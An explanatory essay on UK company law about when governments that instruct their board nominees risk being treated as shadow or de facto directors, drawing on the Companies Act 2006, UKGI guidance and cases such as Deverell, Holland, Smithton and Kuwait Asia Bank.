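# Shadow and de facto director liability for governments that instruct their board nominees

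## Directors, nominees and government shareholders

In UK company law, a person can owe a director's duties and face a director's liabilities without ever holding the office. A de facto director does a director's job without a valid appointment, while a shadow director gives instructions that the company's directors habitually follow. These rules can also apply to governments. A state that buys, rescues or founds a company often chooses one or more of its board members, and if a minister then tells them what to do, the state may take on responsibilities that nobody intended. A government that took board seats at an AI company to steer it would run the same risk.

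A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, and its board of directors takes the main decisions on its behalf. The classic account of a board's work comes from the Cadbury Committee, which wrote the first version of the UK's corporate governance code in 1992. In that account, the board sets the company's strategic aims, provides the leadership to carry them out, supervises the managers and reports to the shareholders. The shareholders appoint the directors and the auditors and satisfy themselves that the governance arrangements are sound. UK Government Investments (UKGI), the state-owned company that looks after many of the government's shareholdings, still teaches this definition in its *Shareholder NED Induction Pack* (2023). The officials UKGI places on boards are non-executive directors (NEDs), board members who are not among the company's managers.

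### What directors owe, and to whom

Sections 171 to 177 of the Companies Act 2006 set out directors' seven general duties. They replaced rules that judges had developed, and courts still interpret the duties in light of those rules.

- Section 171: a director must obey the company's constitution and use each power only for its proper purpose.
- Section 172: a director must act in the way that they believe, in good faith, will best promote the company's success for its shareholders as a whole.
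- Section 173: a director must exercise independent judgment.
- Section 174: a director must show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and more if they have special expertise.
- Section 175: a director must avoid situations in which their own interests, or their duties to somebody else, may conflict with the company's interests.
- Section 176: a director must not accept benefits from outsiders for being a director or for anything they do as one.
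- Section 177: a director must tell the other directors about any interest they have in a transaction that the company is proposing to enter.

Section 170(1) expressly provides that directors owe all of these duties to the company, and it makes no exception for a director chosen by a particular shareholder. If a director does wrong, the claim ordinarily belongs to the company. A shareholder has no complaint merely because "its" director ignored its wishes. Section 172 defines success as benefit to the shareholders as a whole. If the state holds 30 per cent of a company, a director who thinks only about the Treasury neglects the owners of the other 70 per cent. When insolvency threatens, creditors' interests also become relevant, and directors risk liability for wrongful trading (carrying on after they should have seen that insolvency was unavoidable).

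The Supreme Court's decision in *Saxon Woods v Costa* on 14 July 2026 clarified how far a director may pursue a private agenda. Francesco Costa chaired a company whose shareholders had agreed to work towards a sale by the end of 2019, and the company had put him in sole charge of the sale. He thought that a later sale would fetch more, so he delayed and let his fellow directors believe that the company was keeping to the agreement. The pandemic then destroyed the prospect of a profitable sale. Costa argued that he had honestly believed delay to be best for the company, and that section 172 concerns only what a director believes. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary (2026), the justices unanimously rejected this defence, holding that good faith covers a director's conduct as well as their thinking, and that a director must not covertly pursue a strategy that conflicts with the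 one the board has chosen. Costa was not a government nominee, but the reasoning does not depend on who appointed him. An official who pursued a minister's plan without the other directors' knowledge could not rely on the defence that the plan was good.

### Nominee directors

A nominee director is a formally appointed director chosen by a shareholder or other outsider, the appointor. The leading English statement of the nominee's position comes from a dispute over Welsh rugby. Two businessmen, Hawkes and Cuddy, each owned half of a company that ran Neath's rugby club. That company owned half of another, which ran a new regional team, and it nominated Cuddy as one of the regional company's two directors. When the two men fell out, Hawkes complained that Cuddy had failed to stand up for Neath on the regional board. According to *In the matter of Neath Rugby Ltd v Neath-Swansea Ospreys Ltd*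 (Maitland Chambers, 2009), the Court of Appeal held that Cuddy owed his duty as a director to the regional company, and that his nomination had created no duty to Neath.

In a passage of the judgment quoted by the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2009), Lord Justice Stanley Burnton accepted that a nominee may take the appointor's interests into account, provided the nominee genuinely considers each decision best for the company. He also accepted that a nominee can owe the appointor duties for a separate reason, such as being its employee. Those duties cannot detract from the duty to the company. This limit matters a good deal for governments because UKGI's nominees are its employees and so have obligations to it as well as to the company.

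In *Cobden Investments v RWM Langport* (2008; also reported in Corporate Law and Governance, 2008), Mr Justice Warren said that a nominee owes the same duties as any other director, but that the shareholders can relax some of them if they all agree. For example, they might let a nominee negotiate for the appointor against the company, in which case the judge would expect the nominee to stay out of the board's own discussion of the deal. He doubted whether even unanimous shareholders could release a director from the basic duty to act in the company's best interests, and he put the burden of proving any relaxation on the person who relies on it.

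A government that owns every share can give unanimous shareholder consent by itself. UKGI tells its nominees that this consent can help them, but not where insolvency is possible, because creditors' interests then count as well. A government with a minority stake needs every other shareholder to agree, which will rarely happen in a company with outside investors.

### Why governments want a seat

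A board seat gives a government mostly information and access. The nominee cannot simply carry out the government's wishes, and a minority of nominees can lose every vote. UKGI's *Portfolio Operating Principles with Guidance* (2024) calls the nominee an "essential lever" for the shareholder's role and describes a go-between who explains the government's perspective to the board and gives the government a better view of how well the board is working. An internal UKGI guidance note (2021) adds that the nominee should give the responsible department "a direct line of sight" on developments at the company, within the limits of a director's duty of confidentiality, and a candid assessment of the board and the executives.

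The same note describes the nominee as both a director and the shareholder's representative. It advises against giving the seat to an official who makes policy on the company's industry, because that policy would affect a company whose interests the official must also serve. The difficulty is sharper for a state than for most private investors. A pension fund with a board seat is usually just an owner, while UKGI lists up to five roles that government can play towards a single public body: owner, funder, customer, regulator and policy setter.

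The OECD takes a similar position in its guidelines on state-owned companies. It recommends that ministers not sit on boards, because their presence would cast doubt on the board's independence. Officials may sit on boards if governments choose them on merit and apply conflict-of-interest rules to them, and they should have the same legal responsibilities as other directors, with no exemption in law or in practice. These recommendations are addressed to governments and do not bind courts.

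The National Wealth Fund, the UK government's investment bank for infrastructure and clean energy, is an ordinary company under the 2006 Act, and a nominee of the Treasury holds all its shares. Under HM Treasury's *Framework Document National Wealth Fund* (2026), the Chancellor appoints the chair and the non-executive directors, who include a senior UKGI employee nominated by the Treasury. The Treasury also issues a "strategic steer" under an Act of Parliament and must approve certain spending, acquisitions and disposals. In return, it promises the company operational independence. The Treasury thus has several channels of influence over the company, and it sets priorities through the steer rather than through its board nominee. Government nominees also sit on the boards of companies less closely tied to government. The UKGI director who joined the fund's board in August 2024 had been on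 the board of Eutelsat, a satellite operator, since September 2023, according to UKGI's *Our Senior Team*.

A civil servant on a company's board can face conflicting duties when the government and the company want different things. The Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to frustrate government policy, while section 172 requires a director to put the company's success first. According to UKGI's slides, if a minister makes it very clear that they want an outcome contrary to the company's plans, the nominee may have to stand aside from the decision or resign. Departments also give UKGI's nominees indemnities that cover their personal liability, but the nominees still owe their duty to the company.

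### De jure, de facto and shadow directors

Every nominee discussed so far is a de jure director, meaning a person formally appointed to the board. Sections 250 and 251 of the Companies Act extend the law to people who have not been formally appointed.

Section 250 defines "director" to include "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". The definition depends on a person's role rather than their title, so it covers a de facto director, who acts as a director without having been validly appointed. A "consultant" who attends board meetings and takes part in decisions as an equal may be one. A de facto director is a director under the Act and owes the general duties.

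The Supreme Court reached a related result in *Mitchell v Al Jaber* (2025). A sheikh had purported to use a director's powers over a company in liquidation and had dishonestly transferred shares. According to *Supreme Court rules on fiduciary duties and equitable compensation* (2026), by the barristers' chambers No5, the court held that he owed the company fiduciary duties (the strict duties of loyalty that come with managing somebody else's affairs) and was liable as though his position had been lawful.

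Section 251(1) defines a shadow director as a person "in accordance with whose directions or instructions" the company's directors "are accustomed to act". A shadow director exercises influence through the board and need not attend a meeting or sign anything. Witney, in a paper on the duties of shadow directors, observes that it is quite hard to become one because the directors must habitually follow the person's directions or instructions, rather than seek advice. The courts have since clarified what counts as an instruction and a habit, and Parliament has exempted some of what ministers say to boards. A parent company also does not take on the general duties merely because its subsidiary's directors habitually follow its instructions. A state-owned holding company could in principle rely on this exception.

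Being a shadow director matters partly because section 170(5) extends the general duties to shadow directors "where and to the extent that they are capable of so applying". Parliament introduced this wording in 2015 through section 89 of the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act, which also allows the Secretary of State to adapt or disapply particular duties for shadow directors by regulation.

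Section 170(5) does not list which duties can apply to a shadow director. The duty to avoid conflicts of interest applies fairly easily to someone outside the board. The duty to exercise independent judgment fits less well, because the usual complaint about a shadow director is that the other directors have stopped exercising their own judgment.

### Three separate questions

When a government leans on its nominees, three legal questions arise, and people often run them together.

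One question is whether the nominee, as an individual, has breached any of the general duties of directors. According to the official explanatory notes to section 173, directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others unless the company's constitution authorises it. Lord Denning had made the point earlier, in a speech quoted in *Lessons for nominee directors and their appointing shareholders*, by the law firm CMS. He said there is nothing wrong with nominating a director who is "left free to exercise his best judgment" for the company.

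A separate question is whether the state has itself become a de facto or shadow director. The answer depends on what ministers and officials did and how the board as a whole responded, not on the nominee's conscience.

A state that is not a director of any kind might still seem liable for its nominee's wrongs, just as an employer is often liable for an employee's negligence. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, considered this issue in *Kuwait Asia Bank v National Mutual Life Nominees* (1990). According to the headnote on lawreports.nz, a shareholder had appointed two directors, the company failed, and the court had to decide whether the shareholder was responsible for their negligence and whether they were its agents.

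Liability for a nominee's wrongs is different from liability for one's own. The Privy Council's press summary (2015) of *Central Bank of Ecuador v Conticorp* (2015) records that an investment fund exchanged loans and business interests with a face value of more than $190 million for securities. The fund's nominee director, Mr Taylor, had known from the start that his appointors did not want him to question their instructions, and the judges concluded that the fund acted only on those instructions. They found that the people behind the instructions had behaved dishonestly and held that the fund could recover $191 million, according to JHA's *Privy Council reverses findings of fact in dishonesty case*. That liability rested on the appointors' own dishonesty, so a minister who gives a clumsy instruction in good faith is in a very different position.

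The answers can differ. Suppose that a government owns 30 per cent of a company and has chosen two of its nine directors, Ali and Brown. The board is about to vote on closing a factory, and the minister telephones both nominees and tells them to vote against it. Ali does so without opening the papers. Brown reads them, concludes that the closure would cost the company more than it saved, and also votes against it.

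Ali has breached section 173, even if keeping the factory open was the right decision. UKGI's slides state explicitly that blindly following an appointor is wrong even where the vote would not harm the company. Brown has not breached any duty, although both directors voted the same way and the minister was equally pleased with both votes.

The state has almost certainly not become a shadow director. One telephone call does not show that the directors are accustomed to following its instructions, and two of the nine directors are not, on an ordinary reading, "the directors" of the company. If the minister instead sent instructions to the whole board every month for two years, and the directors considered each one carefully and agreed with it every time, the state would look much more like a person whose instructions the board is accustomed to follow, even though no director would necessarily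 have breached section 173.

Whether the state must pay for Ali's breach depends on the capacity in which she voted. If she voted as the government's agent or employee, the company can argue that the government is liable for what she did. That argument is much weaker if she voted as a director of the company, the only office that gave her a vote, even if UKGI pays her salary.

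## Who counts as a director in the Deverell, Holland and Smithton cases

The Companies Act covers de facto directors in one sentence and shadow directors in another, and judges have had to work out the rest. Many of the cases began when a company failed and a liquidator or tax authority looked for somebody who could make good the losses. Finding that the appointed directors had taken few of the important decisions, it pursued the person who had. No government was the alleged director in any of the cases below, so applying them to a state means arguing by analogy from parent companies, lenders, founders and consultants.

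### Shadow directors: Hydrodam and Deverell

The modern tests start from *Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd* (1994). Hydrodam belonged, through a chain of other companies, to Eagle Trust plc, and its only appointed directors were two Channel Islands companies. After it went into liquidation, the liquidator sued 14 defendants for wrongful trading, among them directors of Eagle Trust. Two of these directors asked Mr Justice Millett to strike out the claims against them, and he did so. To prove that someone is a shadow director, he said, a claimant must show:

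1. who the company's directors are;
2. that the defendant told those directors how to act in relation to the company;
3. that the directors acted as the defendant told them to;
4. that they were accustomed to do so.

He also wanted to see "a pattern of behaviour in which the board did not exercise any discretion", according to the extract in Vistra's *The Deverell case*.

Millett rejected the liquidator's argument that a parent company's directors are automatically shadow directors of its subsidiaries, in a passage that Lord Hope later quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010). When directors give instructions as the parent's board, they act for the parent, so only the parent becomes a shadow director. On that reasoning, if the board of a state-owned holding company habitually instructed a subsidiary's directors, the holding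 company would be the shadow director, not the officials on its board.

Under Millett's remark about discretion, a board that thought about each instruction and then followed it would fall outside the definition, however often it did so. The Court of Appeal removed that limit in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, reported in January 2000. The Secretary of State sought to disqualify John Deverell and Peter Hopkins from acting as company directors under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, which defines a shadow director in essentially the same way as the Companies Act. At trial, Judge Cooke looked for a board that had "cast itself in a subservient role" and used little or no independent judgment. The Secretary of State appealed and won, and the law firm bulletin CMS Law-Now described the Court of Appeal's reading as considerably wider than the trial judge's.

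Lord Justice Morritt set out his conclusions as a series of propositions, which the High Court quoted at length in *Instant Access Properties Limited v Rosser* (2018). He said the definition exists to identify people, other than professional advisers, who have "real influence in the corporate affairs of the company". He added that its purpose is to protect the public, so courts should not read it narrowly just because disqualification resembles a punishment.

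That influence need not cover everything the company does, but on CMS Law-Now's reading of the judgment, it must cover matters essential to the company's governance, including its financial decisions. A government that left pay, marketing and recruitment to the board but habitually decided which factories stayed open could therefore be a shadow director. It is less clear whether control over something narrower and less connected to the company's finances, such as the wording of an annual report, would be enough.

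Whether a communication is a direction or instruction is an objective question. A claimant need not prove that the sender expected obedience or that the directors felt bound to obey. In many cases, Morritt said, "it will suffice to prove the communication and its consequence". What the parties call the communication is only one factor. For example, a minister might open a letter by saying that the decision is entirely for the board. That sentence would carry some weight, but less each time the board did what the minister asked in the rest of the letter.

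Advice can also make someone a shadow director. The Act excludes advice given in a professional capacity, such as a solicitor's, and Morritt inferred that other advice may fall within the definition. He said that direction, instruction and advice all have "guidance" in common. Witney's point that seeking a person's advice does not make that person a shadow director therefore holds for a board that makes up its own mind after hearing the advice, but may not hold for one that always follows it. On its own, this would be alarming for governments, because officials offer companies guidance all the time, but Parliament has since exempted some of what ministers say.

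The board does not have to be subservient either. Proof that the directors surrendered their discretion is enough, but Morritt thought that Judge Cooke, by requiring subservience, had added a condition that the Act does not contain. Morritt also warned that earlier judges' images of puppet masters and cats' paws imply more control than the definition requires. The case summary *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* records that if the directors usually took a person's advice, it does not matter that they used their own judgment when the person gave none. It also records that if they were accustomed to follow instructions, the claimant need not show that they did so mechanically rather than after consideration. A board that receives a minister's instructions every month, weighs each one and always agrees can therefore still put the state at risk of liability.

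Finally, a shadow director's role need not be secret. Morritt gave the example of someone living abroad who owns all the shares in a company and operates it through a local board. The owner openly tells the board what to do from time to time but takes no part in management. Such an owner may be a shadow director. This is the closest example in the case law to a government department with a wholly owned company.

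### Where influence stops short of direction

In *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), Mr Justice Lewison addressed the concern that any large lender or customer would risk being treated as a shadow director if every kind of real influence counted. He accepted that a lender may monitor what happens to its money and attach conditions to its support, even where the directors feel that they have little practical choice but to agree. The same goes for a customer with enough buying power to dictate terms. Witney cites an earlier case, *Re PTZFM*, in which the judge thought it significant that the lenders were protecting their own interests and that the directors were free to accept or reject the offer. In *Instant Access*, Mr Justice Morgan said that similar comments apply to an influential shareholder.

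These remarks do not fit perfectly with *Deverell*. A bank that says "close the northern division or we will not renew the loan" has made a communication, and if the division closes, the communication has had a consequence. The likely explanation is that the lender is offering a bargain, which the company can in principle refuse and gets something in return for accepting. An instruction asks the directors to exercise their powers in a certain way because of who is asking. This distinction can be hard to apply when a company has only one possible lender.

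A government that rescues a company with a loan, on condition that the company keeps 2,000 jobs for three years, looks like Lewison's lender. Suppose the loan agreement does not mention suppliers, but an official rings the chief executive before every large contract to say which bidder should win, and the board always picks that bidder. Those calls would be evidence of direction, even though the government is also a creditor, because the loan would not explain them.

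### What "accustomed to act" means

Millett's fourth step has caused the most trouble because it requires both that a habit exist and that "the directors" be the ones who have it.

Witney says occasional compliance is not enough, but the instructions need not be frequent. The overseas owner in *Deverell* gives instructions only from time to time, and what matters is how the board usually responds to them. A department that intervened in three major financial decisions over four years, and was obeyed each time, might be at greater risk of being held a shadow director than one that sent weekly emails the directors often ignored.

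Since a habit takes time to form, an outsider will give instructions for a period before becoming a shadow director. In *Ultraframe*, Lewison considered whether the law should treat such a person as a shadow director from the beginning once the habit is established. He decided that it should not, at least to the extent that transactions the company made before its board became accustomed to act on the instructions are not retrospectively invalidated. This leaves some gap, because a government's first instruction, given in the middle of a crisis, may be its most expensive but is the least likely to make it a shadow director.

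Enough of the board must also be in the habit of following instructions. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others*, decided in 2004, Mr Justice Hart required all the directors, "or at least a consistent majority of them", to have been accustomed to follow the alleged shadow director. Lewison adopted a similar test the next year, holding that it is enough if "a governing majority of the board" is accustomed to obey. He admitted that "the directors of the company" is an awkward way of saying "most of the directors", but reasoned that a literal reading would let one inactive director, who follows nobody's instructions, protect the person who really controlled the company.

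On a board of nine where everyone takes part, a governing majority is five, so a shareholder that appoints a minority of the board needs other directors to follow its instructions as well. The test is whether directors follow instructions, regardless of who appointed them. A government with two nominees might still be a shadow director if three independent directors habitually followed the nominees' lead because they knew it came from the minister. A government that had appointed six of the nine would not be one if the six made up their own minds. Lewison's phrase may also help a claimant where some directors are inactive. If four of the nine never took part, a claimant could argue that any three of the other five governed the company.

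In 2013 the government was worried about people who hide behind "front" directors, and some respondents to its consultation tentatively suggested lowering this threshold so that control of a single director would be enough. They were cautious because the change might have caught ordinary joint ventures and private equity investments, where investors routinely choose directors. As Witney recounts, the government invited views on the idea in April 2014 and dropped it later that year. The draft legislation instead proposed a narrower measure against people who instruct a single director. A court that had disqualified a director for misconduct would also be able to disqualify the person whose instructions had led to it.

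### What a shadow director owes the company

For some years, a shadow director could owe the company relatively few duties. In *Ultraframe*, Lewison distinguished the specific obligations that statutes place on shadow directors from fiduciary duties. He thought that a typical shadow director, who exerts influence indirectly and never handles the company's assets, would not usually owe fiduciary duties, and that the argument against imposing them was even stronger where the person had been pursuing his own interests throughout.

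Mr Justice Newey took a different view in *Vivendi v Richards* (2013). According to Burges Salmon's *Do shadow directors owe duties too*, Murray Richards was a consultant to Centenary Holdings, and his contract required him to serve it faithfully. Stephen Bloch was its formally appointed director. Centenary's liquidators had transferred the right to sue to Vivendi (Brown, 2014, *Vivendi SA v Richards*), which claimed that the two men had caused Centenary to make nine payments totalling over £10 million in 2004 and 2005. According to the law firm Walker Morris (2014), the payments went against the interests of Centenary's creditors, and the judge made a finding of dishonesty.

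Newey said that *Ultraframe* "understates the extent to which shadow directors owe fiduciary duties". He accepted that such duties arise when a person takes on responsibility, but he judged this objectively. Someone who becomes a trustee takes on a trustee's duties, whatever he privately intends, and someone who takes it upon himself to tell a board what to do can likewise be taken to accept some responsibility for the result. A shadow director will therefore typically owe duties in relation "at least to the directions or instructions that he gives". These will normally include a duty of good faith, which means giving instructions in the company's interests rather than his own.

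Newey's rule is harder on a government than on most private controllers. A founder who instructs a board usually wants the company to make money. A minister may want it to keep an unprofitable plant open until after an election, or to refuse a lucrative foreign customer. Refusing the customer may be honourable, but a good public reason may not concern the company's success. If the state is a shadow director and owes the duty that Newey described, it cannot show good faith towards the company merely by proving that it acted in the public interest. Lewison's approach would have been less strict, because he treated the pursuit of one's own interests as a sign that there was no duty. Morgan thought in *Instant Access* that this was probably wrong, because a person who pursues his own interests may owe the duty and breach it.

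In *Sukhoruchkin v Van Bekestein* (2014), the Court of Appeal mentioned the two approaches but did not choose between them, saying only that the law was "not entirely settled". Parliament amended section 170(5) the following year, but that did not settle it either. In *Standish v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2019), Mr Justice Trower held that, under the section, a person does not owe all the fiduciary duties of a formally appointed director merely because they are a shadow director. Corporate Law and Governance's *the extent of the duties owed by shadow directors* (2019) quotes the passage.

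Morgan had already explained why an all-or-nothing answer would work badly. A formally appointed director is responsible for everything the company does and can be liable for failing to act. Morgan did not need to decide whether a shadow director is also liable for staying silent, or whether he can avoid a conflict of interest simply by giving no instruction on the matter, so he left both questions open. He also noticed an oddity in section 1157 of the Companies Act, which lets a court excuse a company's officer who acted honestly and reasonably. On his reading, a shadow director is not an officer, so a court could excuse the appointed director for a technical breach but not the person who had been instructing him. To avoid this result, Morgan suggested treating the shadow director's own duty as one to act honestly and reasonably.

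He was more definite about the simplest case. If a person instructs the directors, intending them to act on the instruction, and they do so and the company loses money, it could well be appropriate to make that person pay.

### De facto directors: the Holland case

According to Lord Collins in *Holland*, English courts for almost 150 years used the term "de facto director" only for people whose appointment was defective or had ended. That changed in 1988 with *Re Lo-Line Electric Motors*. After the company's last remaining director absconded to the United States, a former director who had stayed on as production manager took over running it. The judge held that he could consider the man's conduct as a director although nobody had reappointed him.

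In *Hydrodam* Millett defined the newer kind of de facto director as someone who performs functions that only a director can properly perform. Helping to manage the company is not enough, because employees below board level do that too. Two years later, in *Re Richborough Furniture*, the court held that a consultant was not a de facto director, even though he had negotiated with the company's creditors and done part of a finance director's job. The judge said that a person must have the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether they were acting as a director or in another role, such as shareholder or consultant. Lord Hope approved that approach in *Holland*, and it is useful to a government, which can almost always point to another role.

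*Holland* arose from a tax scheme. From 1999 Michael Holland and his wife Linda ran a business that handled the pay and tax of contractors, mainly in information technology. The contractors became employees of 42 separate companies, and each received a non-voting share so that they could take most of their income as dividends. The scheme depended on each company keeping its profits under £300,000 to qualify for the lower rate of corporation tax for small companies. The Hollands and their advisers had missed a rule that treated Mr Holland as controlling all 42, so the companies had to share a single £300,000 limit and owed tax at the higher rate. On 18 August 2004 a leading tax barrister advised that the companies would ultimately lose the argument. The companies kept paying dividends until 13 October without setting money aside for the extra tax, and collapsed owing about £3.5 million to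 the tax authority, HMRC, their only creditor.

HMRC sued Mr Holland for the unlawful dividends under section 212 of the Insolvency Act 1986. That section covers de facto directors but not shadow directors, so HMRC had to prove that he was a de facto director of the 42 companies. But each company already had a director, another company called Paycheck (Directors Services) Ltd, and the Hollands were directors of Paycheck. When a contractor was due a dividend, a computer program produced the minutes of a directors' meeting with a copy of Mr Holland's signature, "for and on behalf of" Paycheck. Mr Holland undoubtedly took the decisions, but the parties disputed whether he took them as a director of the 42 companies or only as a director of Paycheck.

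The trial judge held that Mr Holland was a de facto director and limited his liability to the higher-rate tax for the last two months of trading, about £144,000. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and in November 2010 the Supreme Court dismissed HMRC's appeal by three to two.

Lord Hope, in the majority, held that as long as a person acts entirely within his role as a director of a corporate director, the law attributes his acts to that role. He thought that asking instead whether the person was the guiding spirit of the company would create far too much uncertainty. Lord Collins asked whether Holland was part of the "corporate governing structure" of the 42 companies and had assumed a role in them that carried a director's fiduciary duties, and concluded that he was not and had not. He reasoned that if taking all the decisions through a corporate director were enough, the person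 behind every corporate director would be a de facto director, and that so large a change should be left to Parliament. Lord Saville agreed, and stressed that a company is legally separate from the people who run it.

The dissenters looked at what Mr Holland had actually done. Lord Walker called it "the most arid formalism" to say that he had acted only for Paycheck, and feared that the decision would encourage cautious people to shelter behind artificial companies. In his view, being a director of one company does not prevent a person from also acting as a director of another. Lord Clarke imagined a case in which Mrs Holland was Paycheck's only director and paid the dividends on her husband's instructions without thinking about them. He believed that Mr Holland would then plainly have been a de facto director, and could not see why a seat on Paycheck's board should put him in a better position.

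The dissent describes more naturally who ran the companies, but the majority's view is the law. The majority's view helps an official who sits on the board of a state holding company and does only that board's work, even if the holding company is itself a director of another company. It helps a minister who deals directly with a company's managers much less, because the minister has no intermediate directorship to which a court could attribute those acts. It gives no protection against a claim of shadow directorship, which HMRC never made in Holland.

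### Why Mr Naggar escaped

*Smithton v Naggar* is closer to the position of a government with a large shareholding. Smithton, then called Hobart Capital Markets, was a joint venture in which Dawnay Day International held just over half of the voting rights and Hobart's managers held the rest. Guy Naggar chaired Dawnay Day and had connections with several of Hobart's major clients. Hobart lost money on transactions with clients who had come to it through him, according to the case summary *Smithton Ltd v Naggar*, and it sued him as a de facto or shadow director. Mrs Justice Rose held in 2013 that he was neither. The Court of Appeal found no basis for disturbing her findings on 10 July 2014, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *de facto directorships and substantial property transactions* (2014).

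Lady Justice Arden used the appeal to collect the points that matter when a court decides whether somebody is a de facto director. She started from Lord Collins's question in *Holland*, whether the person was part of the company's system of governance and had assumed the status and function of a director. Her further points, which Morgan quotes in *Instant Access*, were these:

- The person may be a de facto director even if nobody ever tried to appoint him.
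- The court may have to decide in what capacity he was acting.
- It will usually have to establish how the company was governed, so that it can tell whether his acts were a director's acts.
- What he did matters, and his job title does not decide the question.
- It is no defence that he honestly believed he was not acting as a director.
- The court should look at the cumulative effect of everything he did, in context, although a single act might be enough in an exceptional case.
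- It is relevant whether the company considered him a director and presented him as one, and whether outsiders thought that he was.
- Being consulted about the board's decisions, or asked to approve them, does not in general make him a director, because somebody else is making the decision.
- What he did before or after the period in dispute may throw light on what he was doing during it.

Several of these points favoured Naggar. According to vLex's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors*, neither the joint venture agreement nor any of Hobart's applications to its regulators named him as a director. He also had other reasons to take an interest in the business, since he chaired the majority shareholder and knew important clients. Walker Morris says the trial depended on which "hat" he was wearing. Someone who asks about a trade because his company has invested in the broker, or because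 he knows the client, is not necessarily acting as a director of the broker.

The point about consultation and approval is the most useful to governments. The Treasury must approve certain spending by the National Wealth Fund, and many private investors have similar rights over large transactions. On Arden's approach, a shareholder does not generally become a director because the board must ask it before buying a business. The board decides what it wants to do, and the shareholder allows or stops it. The position would be different if the board had no proposal of its own and waited for the shareholder to send one. Law360's *UK Court Sheds Light On De Facto And Shadow Directors* (2014) treated the decision as some reassurance that investors can be active stewards of a company without taking on the board's responsibilities. That seems right, provided the board keeps making decisions.

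The Supreme Court held the sheikh liable in *Mitchell v Al Jaber* (2025), so a minister who signed a contract in a company's name would probably not succeed in arguing that the signature was never valid.

### How far the two categories overlap

Millett had insisted in *Hydrodam* that the categories do not overlap, because a de facto director claims to be a director, while a shadow director claims not to be one and "lurks in the shadows". Later judges mostly abandoned this distinction. In *Re Kaytech International plc*, in 1999, Lord Justice Robert Walker said that the two labels are not necessarily mutually exclusive, because both describe someone who was never formally appointed but has real influence over how a company is governed. Once courts stopped requiring a de facto director to claim the title, and *Deverell* had established that a shadow director need not hide, Millett's contrast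 no longer separated the two categories. Lord Collins thought in *Holland* that the distinction had become impossible to maintain. Arden was more cautious in *Smithton*, saying that the concepts are different, "but there is some overlap".

One person can be both a de facto director and a shadow director. Someone who negotiated and approved all of a company's loans, as a finance director would, would be a de facto director. If he also habitually told the board which subsidiaries to sell, he would be a shadow director too. The distinction still matters because some statutory claims can be brought against only one kind of director. HMRC lost in *Holland* under a section that does not cover shadow directors, whereas the wrongful trading provisions cover both. A de facto director also owes the full set of directors' duties, but a shadow director may not.

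*Instant Access* shows how a person can be a shadow director or a de facto director without being both. The company earned commission from property developers when its members bought homes, and shared it with two companies in the British Virgin Islands. James Moore and Bradley Rosser had interests in all three companies, but neither was a formally appointed director of Instant Access at the relevant time. Its appointed directors were Maria Gifford, an accountant with no real business experience, and Lumley Management, a company that supplied its services as a director. The liquidators claimed that Moore and Rosser had used their control to give away commission that belonged to Instant Access.

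Morgan found that Moore and Rosser were shadow directors for at least some of the company's activities. Phillip Donnison, who acted for Lumley, admitted that it took its instructions from Rosser and, less often, from Moore. The former chief operating officer agreed in cross-examination that everyone did what Rosser said. Gifford sometimes refused to go along with the two men, but Morgan still found that she was accustomed to act on their instructions, so a director can meet that test despite occasional refusals. Moore and Rosser were not de facto directors, however. Morgan said they had no need to be, because the appointed directors would deal with any board matter as the two men wished. The shadow director finding did not win the case for the liquidators. Maitland Chambers' *Instant Access Properties Ltd (in liquidation) v Bradley John Rosser* records that they failed to establish a breach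 of fiduciary duty.

### What evidence proves each

The evidence in a claim about a de facto director is mostly about the person's own activities. A claimant would look for board minutes that show him deciding matters alongside the appointed directors, or letters that present him as one of them. Attending board meetings is ambiguous evidence on its own. Rosser went to board meetings at Instant Access and reported on the management of the business, but directors can invite anyone to report, and Morgan distinguished reporting to the board from instructing it.

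A claimant alleging that someone was a shadow director needs evidence of what that person told the directors and what the directors did next. Emails and notes of telephone calls can show the first, and later board decisions can show the second. Directors can also testify about whose wishes they followed, as Donnison did.

| | De facto director | Shadow director |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | The person did a director's work as part of the company's governing structure | The directors were accustomed to act on the person's directions or instructions |
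| Whose conduct matters most | The person's own | The person's, and the response of a governing majority of the board |
| How much is needed | Usually the cumulative effect of many acts; exceptionally one | A pattern |
| Titles and labels | Relevant if the company or outsiders treated the person as a director, but not decisive | Calling an instruction "advice" is relevant, but not decisive |
| The person's own beliefs | Honestly believing that one is not a director is no defence | An expectation of obedience is relevant, but the claimant need not prove it |
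| Likely answers | "I was acting as a shareholder, a consultant or a director of another company" | "I gave professional advice", "I set terms for a loan" or "the board was free to refuse, and sometimes did" |

A government is more likely to face a claim that it is a shadow director than a claim that it is a de facto director. Ministers rarely attend board meetings or sign a company's contracts, but they do write to boards. Shadow directorship may also be easier for claimants to prove. Devi Shah of Mayer Brown (2014), commenting on *Smithton*, said that the cases set a high bar for de facto directors, while courts had found somebody to be a shadow director on a number of occasions.

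Proof of status is only part of the claim. Morgan said that a court should focus on the decision under challenge and ask whether the person took part in it as a de facto director, or gave an instruction about it that the appointed directors acted on. If a department had directed a company's borrowing for years, and the company then lost its money on an acquisition that the department never mentioned, the history of the loans would help to show that the state was a shadow director, but not that it had anything to do with the acquisition.

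## Two shareholders with board nominees, Kuwait Asia Bank and Pioneer International

A government that buys part of a company and chooses a few of its directors is in much the same position as two commercial shareholders that creditors sued. Kuwait Asia Bank and Pioneer International, an Australian concrete group, each owned a large minority of a company that later collapsed and had nominees on its board. The bank escaped liability in 1990, but Pioneer was held liable in 1995.

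### Why Kuwait Asia Bank was not liable

Kuwait Asia Bank had placed two of its employees on the five-member board of a New Zealand company that took deposits. After the company failed, the depositors' trustee, National Mutual Life Nominees, sued the directors for negligence and also sued the bank. The bank had no place of business in New Zealand, according to the Privy Council's *Kuwait Asia Bank E.C. v. National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd* (1990), and it applied to set the proceedings aside. The judges therefore had to decide whether the trustee had an arguable case against the bank before a trial could test any evidence about what the bank had said to its two employees.

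The Privy Council rejected every ground of liability, including agency. It held that a shareholder acting in good faith does not owe the company's creditors a duty to make sure the directors it chooses are careful and competent. Otherwise a shareholder who had risked only the price of its shares could have to pay the company's debts, and limited liability would give it little protection.

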